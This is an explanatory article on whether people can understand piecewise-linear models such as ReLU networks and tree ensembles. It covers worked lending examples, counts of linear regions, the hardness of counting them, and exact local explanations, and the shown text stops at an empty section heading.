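# Can people understand piecewise-linear models? Deep ReLU networks and tree ensembles

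## What are piecewise-linear models, and what does it mean to understand one?

A piecewise-linear model divides the space of possible inputs into regions and uses a single linear formula to make predictions in each region. Two of the most widely used families of machine learning models have this form. Deep neural networks with rectified linear units (ReLU networks) apply a different linear formula in each region. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, usually predict a constant in each region, which is a linear formula with all slopes equal to zero. A person can read any one of these formulas, but a trained model can contain thousands or billions of them, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can understand the whole model.

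### Linear models, trees and ensembles

The inputs to these models are features, measured quantities such as a loan applicant's income or age. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula 10 + 0.5 × income − debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 scores 10 + 30 − 20 = 20. An extra thousand euros of income adds half a point for every applicant. Mathematicians call a formula with a constant term (the 10 here) "affine" and reserve "linear" for formulas without one. Work on these models generally uses "linear" for both, a convention that *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) states explicitly.

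A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, that ends in a fixed prediction. In the usual method of building one, described in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025), an algorithm chooses one question at a time and assigns each final group of cases, called a leaf, the average outcome of the training cases in it. A small tree for the lender might give 5 points to anyone with a debt above 30. Among the remaining applicants, it might give 25 points to those with an income above 50 and 12 to the others. On a chart of income against debt, this tree divides the plane into three rectangles. Each rectangle is a piece, meaning a set of inputs that share one formula or constant.

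A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the training data, then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. If the lender's second tree adds 3 points for incomes above 40 and subtracts 2 for the rest, the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 gets 25 + 3 = 28. Together the two trees cut the chart into five pieces, with scores of 3, 8, 10, 15 and 28. None of these scores appears in a leaf of the first tree, so even with only two trees, a reader has to combine them to learn what the model does.

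### ReLU networks

A ReLU network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through the operation max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network for the same lender might have two units:

- A = max(0, income − debt − 20)
- B = max(0, 2 × debt − income)

Let the score be 5 + 0.5 × A − 0.2 × B. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, A is 20 and B is 0, so the score is 15. Unit A is on and unit B is off, and this list of on and off units is the applicant's activation pattern. Every applicant with the same pattern gets a score from the same formula, because a unit that is on simply passes its sum along and a unit that is off contributes nothing. Working out the four patterns gives the whole model:

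| Unit A | Unit B | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | −5 + 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debt |
| on | on | −5 + 0.7 × income − 0.9 × debt |
| off | on | 5 + 0.2 × income − 0.4 × debt |
| off | off | 5 |

The borders between the pieces are the lines where a unit switches on or off, such as income = 2 × debt. Each border depends on both features, so it slants across the chart. The formulas on either side of a border give the same score there. For example, at an income of 60 and a debt of 30, which is on this border, the two formulas with A on both give 10. Only the slopes change. Beyond the border, an extra thousand euros of income adds 0.7 points instead of 0.5.

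Larger networks repeat the same step. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) write a network with k hidden layers as f = Tₖ₊₁ ∘ σ ∘ Tₖ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₁, where each T forms weighted sums and σ applies max(0, z) to each sum. Units in the first layer have straight borders. A unit in a later layer receives inputs that are already piecewise linear, so its border bends wherever it crosses the border of an earlier unit. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) point out that a bent border can cross itself or consist of separate parts.

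### How the two families differ

A function f of any number of features is continuous piecewise linear if it has no jumps and if finitely many flat-sided regions P₁, …, P_N cover the input space, with f(x) = aᵢ·x + bᵢ on each region Pᵢ. Arora and colleagues proved that every ReLU network with a single output is such a function, and that a network with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 layers can represent any such function of n features exactly. For 30 features, six layers are enough, five of them hidden. The theorem gives no tight limit on the number of units.

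Ordinary tree ensembles fall outside this class because their output jumps at the borders between pieces. Their pieces are boxes, since each border is a threshold on one feature, whereas a network's pieces can have sides at any angle. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) describes this contrast as "shards as opposed to boxes". A continuous function can only approximate a jump with a steep ramp, and the approximation can be highly complex. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studied networks with one hidden layer. By a standard measure of such networks' complexity, a tree's sharp-edged region is infinitely complex, and replacing each jump with a ramp does not help when there are two or more features.

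Model trees lie between the families. They split on one feature at a time, as ordinary trees do, but each leaf holds a simple model, such as a linear formula. The smallest model tree has one split and two leaves. *A Gradient-Based Split Criterion for Highly Accurate and Transparent Model Trees* (Broelemann and Kasneci, 2018) calls this a model stump and reports experiments in which even a stump could predict significantly better than a single simple model.

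| Model | Inside a piece | Borders | At a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One formula for all inputs | None | – |
| Decision tree or tree ensemble | A constant | One feature each | Output jumps |
| Model tree | A linear formula | One feature each | Output usually jumps |
| ReLU network | A linear formula | Usually several features each | Output is continuous, slopes change |

The two families are nevertheless closely related. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network is exactly equivalent to a tree with linear models in its leaves, although the tree splits on weighted sums of features. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) makes the link in the other direction. A ReLU network's slopes are constant within each piece, and a model that outputs those slopes is equivalent to a decision tree with slanted splits.

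Many classifiers turn their final score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. A tree ensemble's output is still piecewise constant after this step, but a network's output becomes curved, so the network's linear formulas describe only the score, not the probability.

### Where people use them

Both families are common on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as loan files or patient records. In 2025 European banking supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these banks mainly used tree-based models for both tasks and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from so small a sample. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), an annex to their article, mentions gradient boosting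 as a typical technique for fraud detection. None of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring, and none let a model keep learning after deployment, so its pieces stay fixed until someone retrains it.

Healthcare is another regulated field in which tree-based models are common, according to *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023). The paper also gives a legal reason for wanting explanations, which is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. Piecewise-linear functions also arise in control engineering, even without machine learning. For a linear system with linear constraints and a quadratic objective, the best controller over a finite horizon is a continuous piecewise-linear function of the system's state, so a ReLU network can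 represent it exactly.

Neither family has a clear lead in accuracy. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a large model pretrained on synthetic tables, on 1,815 datasets that all of them could handle. The best boosted-tree model won on 31.6% of the datasets, the best neural network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The plain ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, was not competitive; the neural networks that did well had more elaborate designs. Pretrained models like TabPFN are not piecewise linear, so the two older families no longer include all the leading models. But in *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, conventional trees and neural networks remained ahead on very large tables and on grouped data, where a model must handle, for example, patients from a hospital absent from its training data.

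### Four meanings of "understanding"

Understanding a model can mean being able to work out its output by hand, predict the effect of a small change in the input, grasp the model as a whole, or notice when it is wrong. A model may support one of these abilities without supporting the others.

Simulatability is researchers' term for working out a model's output by hand. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines it as a person being able to step through every calculation "in reasonable time". He distinguishes the size of a model from the work behind one prediction, since a large tree may need only a short path from its first question to a leaf. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, requires up to 3,000 comparisons for one applicant, which would take about eight hours at ten seconds each. The plain network in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, given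 30 features, would need up to 73,000 multiplications, or about 200 hours at the same pace. Size matters more here than the type of model, and Lipton argues that a deep tree or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Once someone has the local linear model of a ReLU network, they can easily read off the effect of a small change, and the answer is exact until the change crosses a border. In a tree ensemble, a small change nearly always has no effect. In the lender's boosted trees, an applicant with a low debt gains 13 points when income rises from 50 to 51 thousand euros and nothing from the next 40 thousand. For a tree ensemble, it is therefore useful to know how far the input is from the nearest border. Local answers from either kind of model may not hold for other inputs, whereas the weights of a single linear model apply everywhere.

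To understand a whole model, a person must know how its pieces fit together. Broelemann and Kasneci distinguish explanations of a model from explanations of a single prediction. Someone can have a perfect explanation of one applicant's score and not know how the model scores applicants in another piece. Reading each part correctly doesn't guarantee understanding either. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

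To notice an error, a person needs knowledge from outside the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had probably survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withheld the care that kept such patients alive. Someone who computed the model's outputs by hand would reproduce the mistake every time. A doctor who saw only the statement that asthma lowers the risk would have good reason to question it, but someone would first have to find that statement and show it to the doctor.

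### Transparency, explanation and the cost of computing

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton divides the methods that promise understanding into two groups, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. It may apply to the whole model (simulatability), to its separate parts, if each has an intuitive meaning, or to the training algorithm. Post hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism, for instance by pointing to similar past cases. Such explanations don't reduce the model's accuracy, but Lipton warns that they can be plausible yet misleading, especially when their designers aim to please an audience.

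The local linear model of a ReLU network does not fit neatly into either group. Researchers extract it after training, one input at a time, but it is the formula the network actually applies at that input. In practice, the ECB found that its 13 banks had no common understanding of what explainability means. Some could name the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the decision process in detail.

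Computational interpretability measures how much computation it takes to produce a given kind of explanation, rather than how well people understand it. For example, Shapley values score each feature by its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Computing them directly takes a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ for n features, or about a billion steps for 30 features. Filom and colleagues show that for one common version of these scores in a tree ensemble, the number of steps grows only with the number of trees times 2ʳ, where r is the largest number of features in any one tree. With 1,000 trees and eight features per tree, that is 256,000 steps. Computing the 30 scores faster does not make them any easier for a loan officer to use.

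### Simple pieces, opaque wholes

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with data from a 2022 survey of 4,000 Americans. A single decision tree that predicts household income can be written in four sentences, one for each leaf, and explains 28% of the variation in incomes not used to train it. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees explains 55%, but takes 32,000 sentences to write out in the same way. The statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave random forests an "A+" as predictors and an "F" for interpretability. ReLU networks have a similar reputation, and Gaines and Bi note that for most of them even computing the full map of pieces is intractable. People who work with tree ensembles and ReLU networks usually call them black boxes, even though nothing in them is hidden and every piece is a constant or a formula from school algebra.

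## How do the pieces imitate a smooth relationship, and how many are there?

A piecewise-linear model can only approximate a smooth relationship, such as a risk that rises gradually with age. The number of pieces it needs for a given accuracy depends mainly on whether the pieces can slope. The curve x² between 0 and 1 is a convenient test case because the errors are easy to work out by hand.

### Segments and steps

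Straight segments can approximate the curve by joining its points at the ends of n equal intervals between 0 and 1. Each segment runs slightly above the curve, and the gap is widest in the middle of the interval, where it is 1/(4n²). Ten segments therefore have a maximum error of 0.0025.

An ordinary tree can approximate the curve only with steps. The maximum error is smallest when the n steps divide the curve's total rise of 1 equally. Each step then covers a rise of 1/n, and a constant halfway up that rise is wrong by at most 1/(2n), so keeping the error within 0.0025 takes 200 steps. The first step extends from 0 to about 0.07, where the curve is nearly flat, while the last is only 0.0025 wide.

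Higher accuracy makes the difference larger. An error 100 times smaller takes 100 segments or 20,000 steps. Sloped segments don't help when the relationship jumps, as when a benefit stops at a fixed income. A tree reproduces that relationship exactly with a single split.

One hidden layer of ten units is enough for the ten segments:

0.1 × max(0, x) + 0.2 × [max(0, x − 0.1) + max(0, x − 0.2) + … + max(0, x − 0.9)]

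The slope starts at 0.1 and increases by 0.2 as each further unit switches on, up to 1.9. A boosted ensemble can produce the 200 steps by starting at 0.0025 and adding 199 single-split trees, each of which adds 0.005 above its threshold. Every number in both models has a plain meaning, but a person given the ten slopes or the 199 thresholds still has to notice that together they approximate x².

### The same feature can raise or lower the score

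With two features, a slope can change sign from one piece to the next. Let both features run from 0 to 1, and take a network with two units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is 2h₁ − h₂. The two borders, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂, are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangular pieces.

| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Slope on x₁ | Slope on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
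| on | off | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on | on | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | 1 | 3 |
| off | on | −x₁ + x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the lender's network of the previous section, extra income never lowered the score. Here the effect of x₁ depends on where the input lies. When x₂ is 0.3 and x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 0.3, falls to −0.4 at x₁ = 0.7, then climbs to −0.1. When x₂ is 0.8, the output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 0.2, then keeps rising to 1.4 at x₁ = 1. Someone who asks whether x₁ raises the score can therefore get four different answers, depending on the input. The effect of x₂ is easier to describe because its slope is never negative, so raising x₂ never lowers the score anywhere in the model. A person can use that fact without knowing where any border runs.

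The four formulas also contain less information than four unrelated formulas would, because the one for both units on is the sum of the two for one unit on: (2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. In any network with one hidden layer, the formula in a piece is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on there, plus a constant. However, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* points out, a network's borders and formulas depend on the same weights, whereas a tree's borders and leaf values are separate parameters. An engineer can correct the value in one leaf of a tree without changing the rest, but changing a weight inside h₁ moves a border and alters the formula in every piece where h₁ is on.

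### Counting the pieces of one layer

With two features, each unit in a single hidden layer adds one straight line as a border. Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point (general position). The first line cuts the plane into two pieces. The first line also cuts the second into two parts, each of which splits a piece in two, so the second line adds two pieces. In the same way, the third line adds three pieces and the fortieth adds 40. Forty units therefore give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 821 pieces.

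The general formula for n units and d features is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For n = 40 and d = 2, this is 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 again. The number of features matters enormously:

| Features | Pieces with 40 units in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 821 |
| 10 | about 1.2 billion |
| 35 | about 1.1 trillion |

When there are at least as many features as units, every combination of on and off occurs, so n units produce 2ⁿ pieces. A tiny network with 40 units, trained on ordinary credit files with 35 features, has about 1.1 trillion pieces. If everyone on Earth applied for a loan, more than 99% of those pieces would contain nobody. The network has only about 1,500 weights, and they determine the formulas for all the pieces.

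### How depth multiplies pieces

Extra layers can produce far more pieces from the same number of units. The function T(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 0.5) takes two units. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If its output goes into a second layer of the same form, that layer's input runs from 0 to 1 and back, so its output, T(T(x)), rises and falls twice and has four segments. Every further layer doubles the number, so ten layers with 20 units in total produce 1,024 segments, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 from one feature.

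Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization and During Training*, describe how earlier researchers used these triangle waves to build x². The construction starts with the straight line x and subtracts ever smaller waves:

x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

After one wave, the result is the two-segment approximation to x², and after two it is the four-segment one. Four waves give 16 segments and a maximum error just under 0.001. Ten waves give 1,024 segments and an error of about 0.0000002. Despite having so many segments, this function is one that someone can write on one line or describe as x² to six decimal places.

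The same trick works with more features. Guido Montúfar, Razvan Pascanu, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proved in 2014 that a network with L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L and d features can have at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

pieces, a result that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) restates. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and each layer needs at least as many units as there are features. Take 40 units again, this time in four layers of ten, with two features. Each layer can devote five units to each feature and fold its range into five overlapping stretches. That puts 5 × 5 = 25 parts of the plane on top of one another, so whatever the next layer does happens in 25 places at once. Three such layers produce 25³ = 15,625 copies. The last layer cuts each copy into as many as 56 pieces, for a total of 875,000, compared with 821 for the single layer.

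*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) lists three successive upper limits on the number of pieces. The crudest, from 2014, counts every conceivable activation pattern, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, for 40 units. A limit from 2017 also accounts for the number of features and gives 56⁴, or about 9.8 million, for the four layers of ten units. A third, from 2018, is lower still for networks with a narrow layer, because a narrow layer restricts what all later layers can do. The true maximum for this small network therefore lies between 875,000 and 9.8 million.

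### What training actually produces

These figures are the most pieces that carefully chosen weights can produce. A network of any size has just one piece if all its weights are zero. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, investigated where ordinary networks fall between these extremes. They started with a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units (1,024 teeth from 34 units, for example). Adding a little random noise to its weights sharply reduced the number of pieces.

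They then proved that in a network with random weights, which is how training usually starts, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. Their reasoning is that a unit adds a border between pieces each time its weighted sum crosses zero along the line. To add many borders, the sum would have to swing back and forth across zero, which takes either very steep slopes or very precise coordination between layers. Random weights rarely produce either, so a unit in the tenth layer adds about as many borders as a unit in the first.

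Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, to see what training changes. The networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy. The number of pieces along a line started very close to the number of units. It dipped early in training and then recovered, staying close to its initial value throughout. The average distance from an input to the nearest border between pieces stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network with N units. Doubling the size of a network therefore roughly halves the distance over which someone can rely on one local linear model.

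Their second 2019 paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the result from lines to the whole input space. For N units and d features, with N much larger than d, the expected number of pieces is about Nᵈ/d!, roughly the same as for a single layer of N units. For three layers of 32 units and two features, this comes to 96²/2 = 4,608. The formulas above put the maximum for the same network between 35 million and 148 million.

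Hanin and Rolnick tested whether the number of pieces stays low only because the tasks are easy. They trained the three-layer network to memorise random points with random labels, a task that favours a very jagged function. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the number of pieces rose, and rose more when there was more to memorise, but it stayed within a small multiple of 4,608. Different learning rates and initial weight scales made little difference. The proof covers averages over random weights and assumes that slopes stay moderate. The evidence for trained networks comes from experiments on small ones.

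"Surprisingly few" is also relative to an enormous maximum. The count still grows as a power of the number of neurons, with the number of features as the exponent. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 30 features, about the size of the plain network in the previous section's comparison of models, the typical count is more than 10⁴⁸, which is too many for anyone to read through.

Ordinary training leaves much of a deep network's capacity unused. Milkert and colleagues showed this by adding a first phase of training in which the weights are constrained so that each layer always forms a triangle. During this phase, a network with d layers of four units keeps 2ᵈ pieces. A five-layer network trained this way fit smooth curves of a single feature with errors several orders of magnitude below those of the same network trained in the usual way. They argue that ordinary training cannot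 directly aim for more pieces, because small adjustments to the weights give no information about the total number.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this inefficiency in *Expressivity Saturation* by training networks with three hidden layers to copy functions of one feature made of a known number of straight segments. According to a formula for the minimum size, a network needs at least two units for four segments and at least five for 16, though that many may not be enough. In practice, the smallest networks that succeeded in at least two of three attempts had 108 units for four segments and 144 for 16. None of the networks they tried, which had up to 192 units, succeeded with 24 or 32 segments.

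The same researchers also counted every piece of a trained network inside a square. The network had three layers of 32 units, and they again trained it to memorise random labels, this time for between 200 and 10,000 points. It always started with about 1,150 pieces.

| Points to memorise | Pieces after 10,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 452 |
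| 10,000 | 68 |

Up to 500 points, the network used more pieces as the task got harder. Beyond that the count fell, and with 10,000 points the network failed to separate the two labels at all. Judged by size, the model with 68 pieces would seem the easiest to understand, but it had learned almost nothing. The count also depended on the training method. With 5,000 points, a different optimisation algorithm produced 962 pieces instead of 452.

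More pieces don't reliably mean better predictions on realistic tasks either. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted pieces in a flat slice through three training images. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 pieces and 88.0% accuracy. A network trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 pieces and 83.5% accuracy. Another method without labels produced 8,731 pieces and only 66.4% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the ordinary classifier had 78,178 pieces and 80.1% accuracy, while a network trained to place images of the same class close together had 41,413 pieces and 82.0% accuracy.

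### Which count, and can anyone compute it?

Such figures aren't always comparable, because researchers don't all count the same thing. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman identify six definitions of "linear region" in the literature. In some, each activation pattern is a region. In others, a region is an area where the output follows one formula, and these definitions differ on whether the area must be connected or convex (free of dents).

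The definitions give different counts if the two-unit network's output passes through one more ReLU unit, which turns negative scores into zero. The network then has five activation patterns, because the border x₁ + 3x₂ = 2 splits the triangle where both original units are on. The output is zero in three of the five patterns, and their areas join into one, so the function has three formulas and three connected areas. The zero area has a dent, so counting convex pieces means dividing it in two, for a total of four. All of these counts are correct, but a person who only wants to know what the model does would presumably prefer three. The choice matters less for typical networks, since Hanin and Rolnick proved that most activation patterns have their own slopes.

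Whatever the definition, counting the pieces exactly is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve many other counting problems that have no known fast method. The simple formula for one layer holds only when the borders are in general position. Take three units that compare three features in pairs: max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃) and max(0, x₁ − x₃). The formula gives eight pieces, but there are only six, one for each order in which the features can rank. For example, no input has x₁ above x₂, x₂ above x₃ and x₁ below x₃. With many features and comparisons between only some of the pairs, counting the possible combinations is a hard problem in graph theory, and the proof relies on such networks.

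It is easy to tell whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one piece. With two hidden layers, this is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend on the function rather than on the network's units. Stargalla and colleagues show this by turning a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except for a small bump at any solution to the formula, so checking whether the output is flat means determining whether the formula has a solution. Nobody therefore has a fast general method for checking whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function. For deeper networks, no fast method can estimate the number of pieces even to within an exponential factor, unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong.

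These are worst-case results, and the difficulty grows with the number of features. Exact counts are feasible with two or three features, as in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. With hundreds of features, researchers count the pieces along lines or in flat slices, as Hanin and Rolnick did, and also Muthivhi and van Zyl.

### Why the count says little about readability

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the number of pieces as one way to measure the complexity of the models a network can represent. The number has several weaknesses as a measure of how hard a particular model is to understand.

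Neighbouring pieces may hardly differ. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) points out that two functions with the same number of pieces can be nonlinear to very different degrees, depending on the slopes and on the size of each piece. A border where a slope changes from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as one where it changes from 2 to −1. Plate and colleagues used this redundancy to simplify ReLU networks that stand in for chemical processes in planning problems. A solver must search these problems, and the search slows down as the number of pieces grows. Their method removes units that are almost always off, merges units that switch on and off together, and makes units that are almost always on linear. In a problem that combined three such networks, it cut computing time by 40 to 50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference.

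The total number of pieces also doesn't show where they are. Research cited in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) found that late in training, pieces move away from the data points and gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. One formula may then hold for some distance around a clear-cut case, while a borderline case sits among many small pieces.

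Each piece has few neighbours on average, even when the total number of pieces is large. Gaines and Bi proved that with d features, a piece borders at most 2d others on average, regardless of the network's width and depth. In the two-dimensional slices that Muthivhi and van Zyl examined, pieces had about 3.5 sides, and the limit is four. For the network with 30 features and more than 10⁴⁸ pieces, the average is at most 60 neighbours. The list of what could change near one applicant is therefore manageable, though pieces that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than the others.

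Tree ensembles provide the clearest case of a huge count in a simple model. Suppose a boosted ensemble has 100 trees with one split each, and the splits fall at ten different thresholds on each of ten features. The thresholds divide every feature into 11 intervals, so together they cut the input space into 11¹⁰ cells, or about 26 billion, each of which can have its own score. But every tree asks about a single feature. Adding up the ten trees that ask about income gives a step curve with 11 levels, and the same goes for each of the other features. The whole model is

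score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₀(x₁₀),

with one step curve g for each feature. It fits on ten small charts with 110 levels in all. To score an applicant, a person reads one level off each chart and adds up ten numbers. The charts also answer questions about the model as a whole, such as whether a higher income ever lowers the score.

The charts can describe the model because no tree combines two features, which is the principle behind additive models. A ReLU network has the same property if each unit takes only one feature as input, but its charts show bent lines instead of steps. If a tree splits on income and then on debt, the effect of income can depend on debt, and a separate curve for each feature no longer describes the model. Even the two-unit network, with only four pieces, has no single curve for the effect of x₁. As x₁ increases, the output falls and then rises when x₂ is 0.3,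 but never falls when x₂ is 0.8.

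## Can a ReLU network be written out as the linear models it contains?

When a network's units combine several features, separate charts no longer describe the model, but the network still applies one linear formula to each input. Given the weights, a computer can calculate the exact formula and the exact borders of the piece where it holds in a fraction of a second. Writing out the whole network is harder because it has so many pieces. Researchers have tried listing only the pieces that contain data, merging similar pieces, rearranging the pieces as a tree, and keeping only part of each formula.

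### From an input to its formula

In a network with k hidden layers, let Wⱼ be the matrix of weights in layer j and bⱼ its list of constants. The output layer has the weights Wₖ₊₁ and the constant bₖ₊₁, with no ReLU. Four steps lead from an input x to its local linear model:

1. Run x through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. For each hidden layer, form a square matrix Dⱼ with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, which has a one for each unit that is on. For this input, multiplying by Dⱼ has the same effect as applying ReLU.
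3. Multiply the matrices. The weights of the formula are Wₖ₊₁DₖWₖ … D₁W₁. The constant is bₖ₊₁ + Wₖ₊₁Dₖbₖ + … + Wₖ₊₁DₖWₖ … D₁b₁, which carries each layer's constants through the later layers.
4. Express each unit's weighted sum in terms of the features in the same way. The sum must be positive for a unit that is on, and zero or negative for a unit that is off. Together these inequalities define the piece.

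The two-unit network of the previous section has h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the output 2h₁ − h₂. The rows of W₁ are therefore (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ is (−1, 0), W₂ is (2, −1) and b₂ is 0. At the point x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.8, the weighted sums are 0.2 and −0.4, so only the first unit is on and the diagonal of D₁ is (1, 0). Multiplying W₂ by D₁ gives (2, 0), and multiplying this by W₁ gives the weights (2, 2). The constant is (2, 0) times b₁, plus b₂, which is −2. The local linear model is therefore 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which equals 0.4 at this point, the same as the network's output of 2 × 0.2 − 0. It holds wherever x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂.

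Suppose the output then passes through a third ReLU unit, and take the point x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.5. The first two units are both on, so the third unit's weighted sum is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, which is 0.3 here. The piece now has three inequalities: x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ > 2. The first is redundant because every point that satisfies the other two also satisfies it.

The procedure still takes little computation for larger networks. With 35 features and four layers of 40 units, computing the weights of one formula takes about 6,200 multiplications. The piece is defined by 160 inequalities, one per unit, but many are redundant. By the limit Gaines and Bi proved, a piece in such a network has at most 70 neighbours on average.

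### Exact and consistent explanations

Chu, Hu and colleagues derived this solution in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) and named their method OpenBox. OpenBox runs the procedure on every training case, keeps each new formula it finds and can add more when later cases fall into new pieces. They require an explanation to be exact, meaning that the set of linear models is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

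OpenBox's explanations are exact by construction. They are consistent only within a single piece, where all inputs share one formula, because two similar inputs on either side of a border can get different explanations. Neither exactness nor consistency requires the explanations to be readable. Under the OpenBox paper's definition, a model is interpretable if it gives the coefficients behind its decisions in closed form, whether or not anyone can understand them.

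Chu and colleagues tested the method on small pictures of clothing. They trained one network to distinguish ankle boots from bags and another to distinguish coats from pullovers, using 8,000 images for each. Each network had only ten hidden units, which gives 1,024 conceivable activation patterns. The training images fell into 78 pieces for the first network and 23 for the second. The researchers then compared the formula for each of 600 test images per network with the formula for its nearest neighbour. The two formulas were identical in about half of the cases. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's predictions on altered copies of an input, gave less similar explanations for neighbouring images. Its predictions also differed from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

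A formula for one of these images has 784 weights, one for each pixel. Chu and colleagues displayed the weights as pictures, which let a reader take in far more numbers at a glance than a table of credit data would. For boots and bags, the pictures highlighted recognisable parts such as the heel of a boot, but they were cluttered for coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart.

Prohibiting negative weights and favouring weights of zero during training made the pictures clearer. The constrained network's weights highlighted the collar and chest of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. Its accuracy on test images was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% without the constraints. The same constraints reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a single linear model, from 83.9% to 69.8%, or to 79.1% when the researchers swapped the two labels.

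The constraints also simplified the networks. The number of pieces with training images fell from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers. In the second network, one piece contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so a single formula gives the network's output for nearly all of them. That formula classified 89.4% of the images in its piece correctly, which is at least 88% of all the training images. The unconstrained logistic regression reached only 84.7%, so it cannot have been the most accurate linear model for these data. Some of the network's apparent advantage over linear models may therefore come from a weak baseline.

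Chu and colleagues also used the formulas to alter decisions and investigate errors. Zeroing the pixels with the largest weights changed the network's predictions more than zeroing the pixels that LIME ranked highest. The network mistook one coat with a scattered mosaic pattern for a pullover because the pattern overlapped more with the pixels that counted towards pullovers. The researchers judged the clarity of these pictures themselves and did not test whether other people could use them to predict the network's decisions.

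### Nearly one formula per borrower

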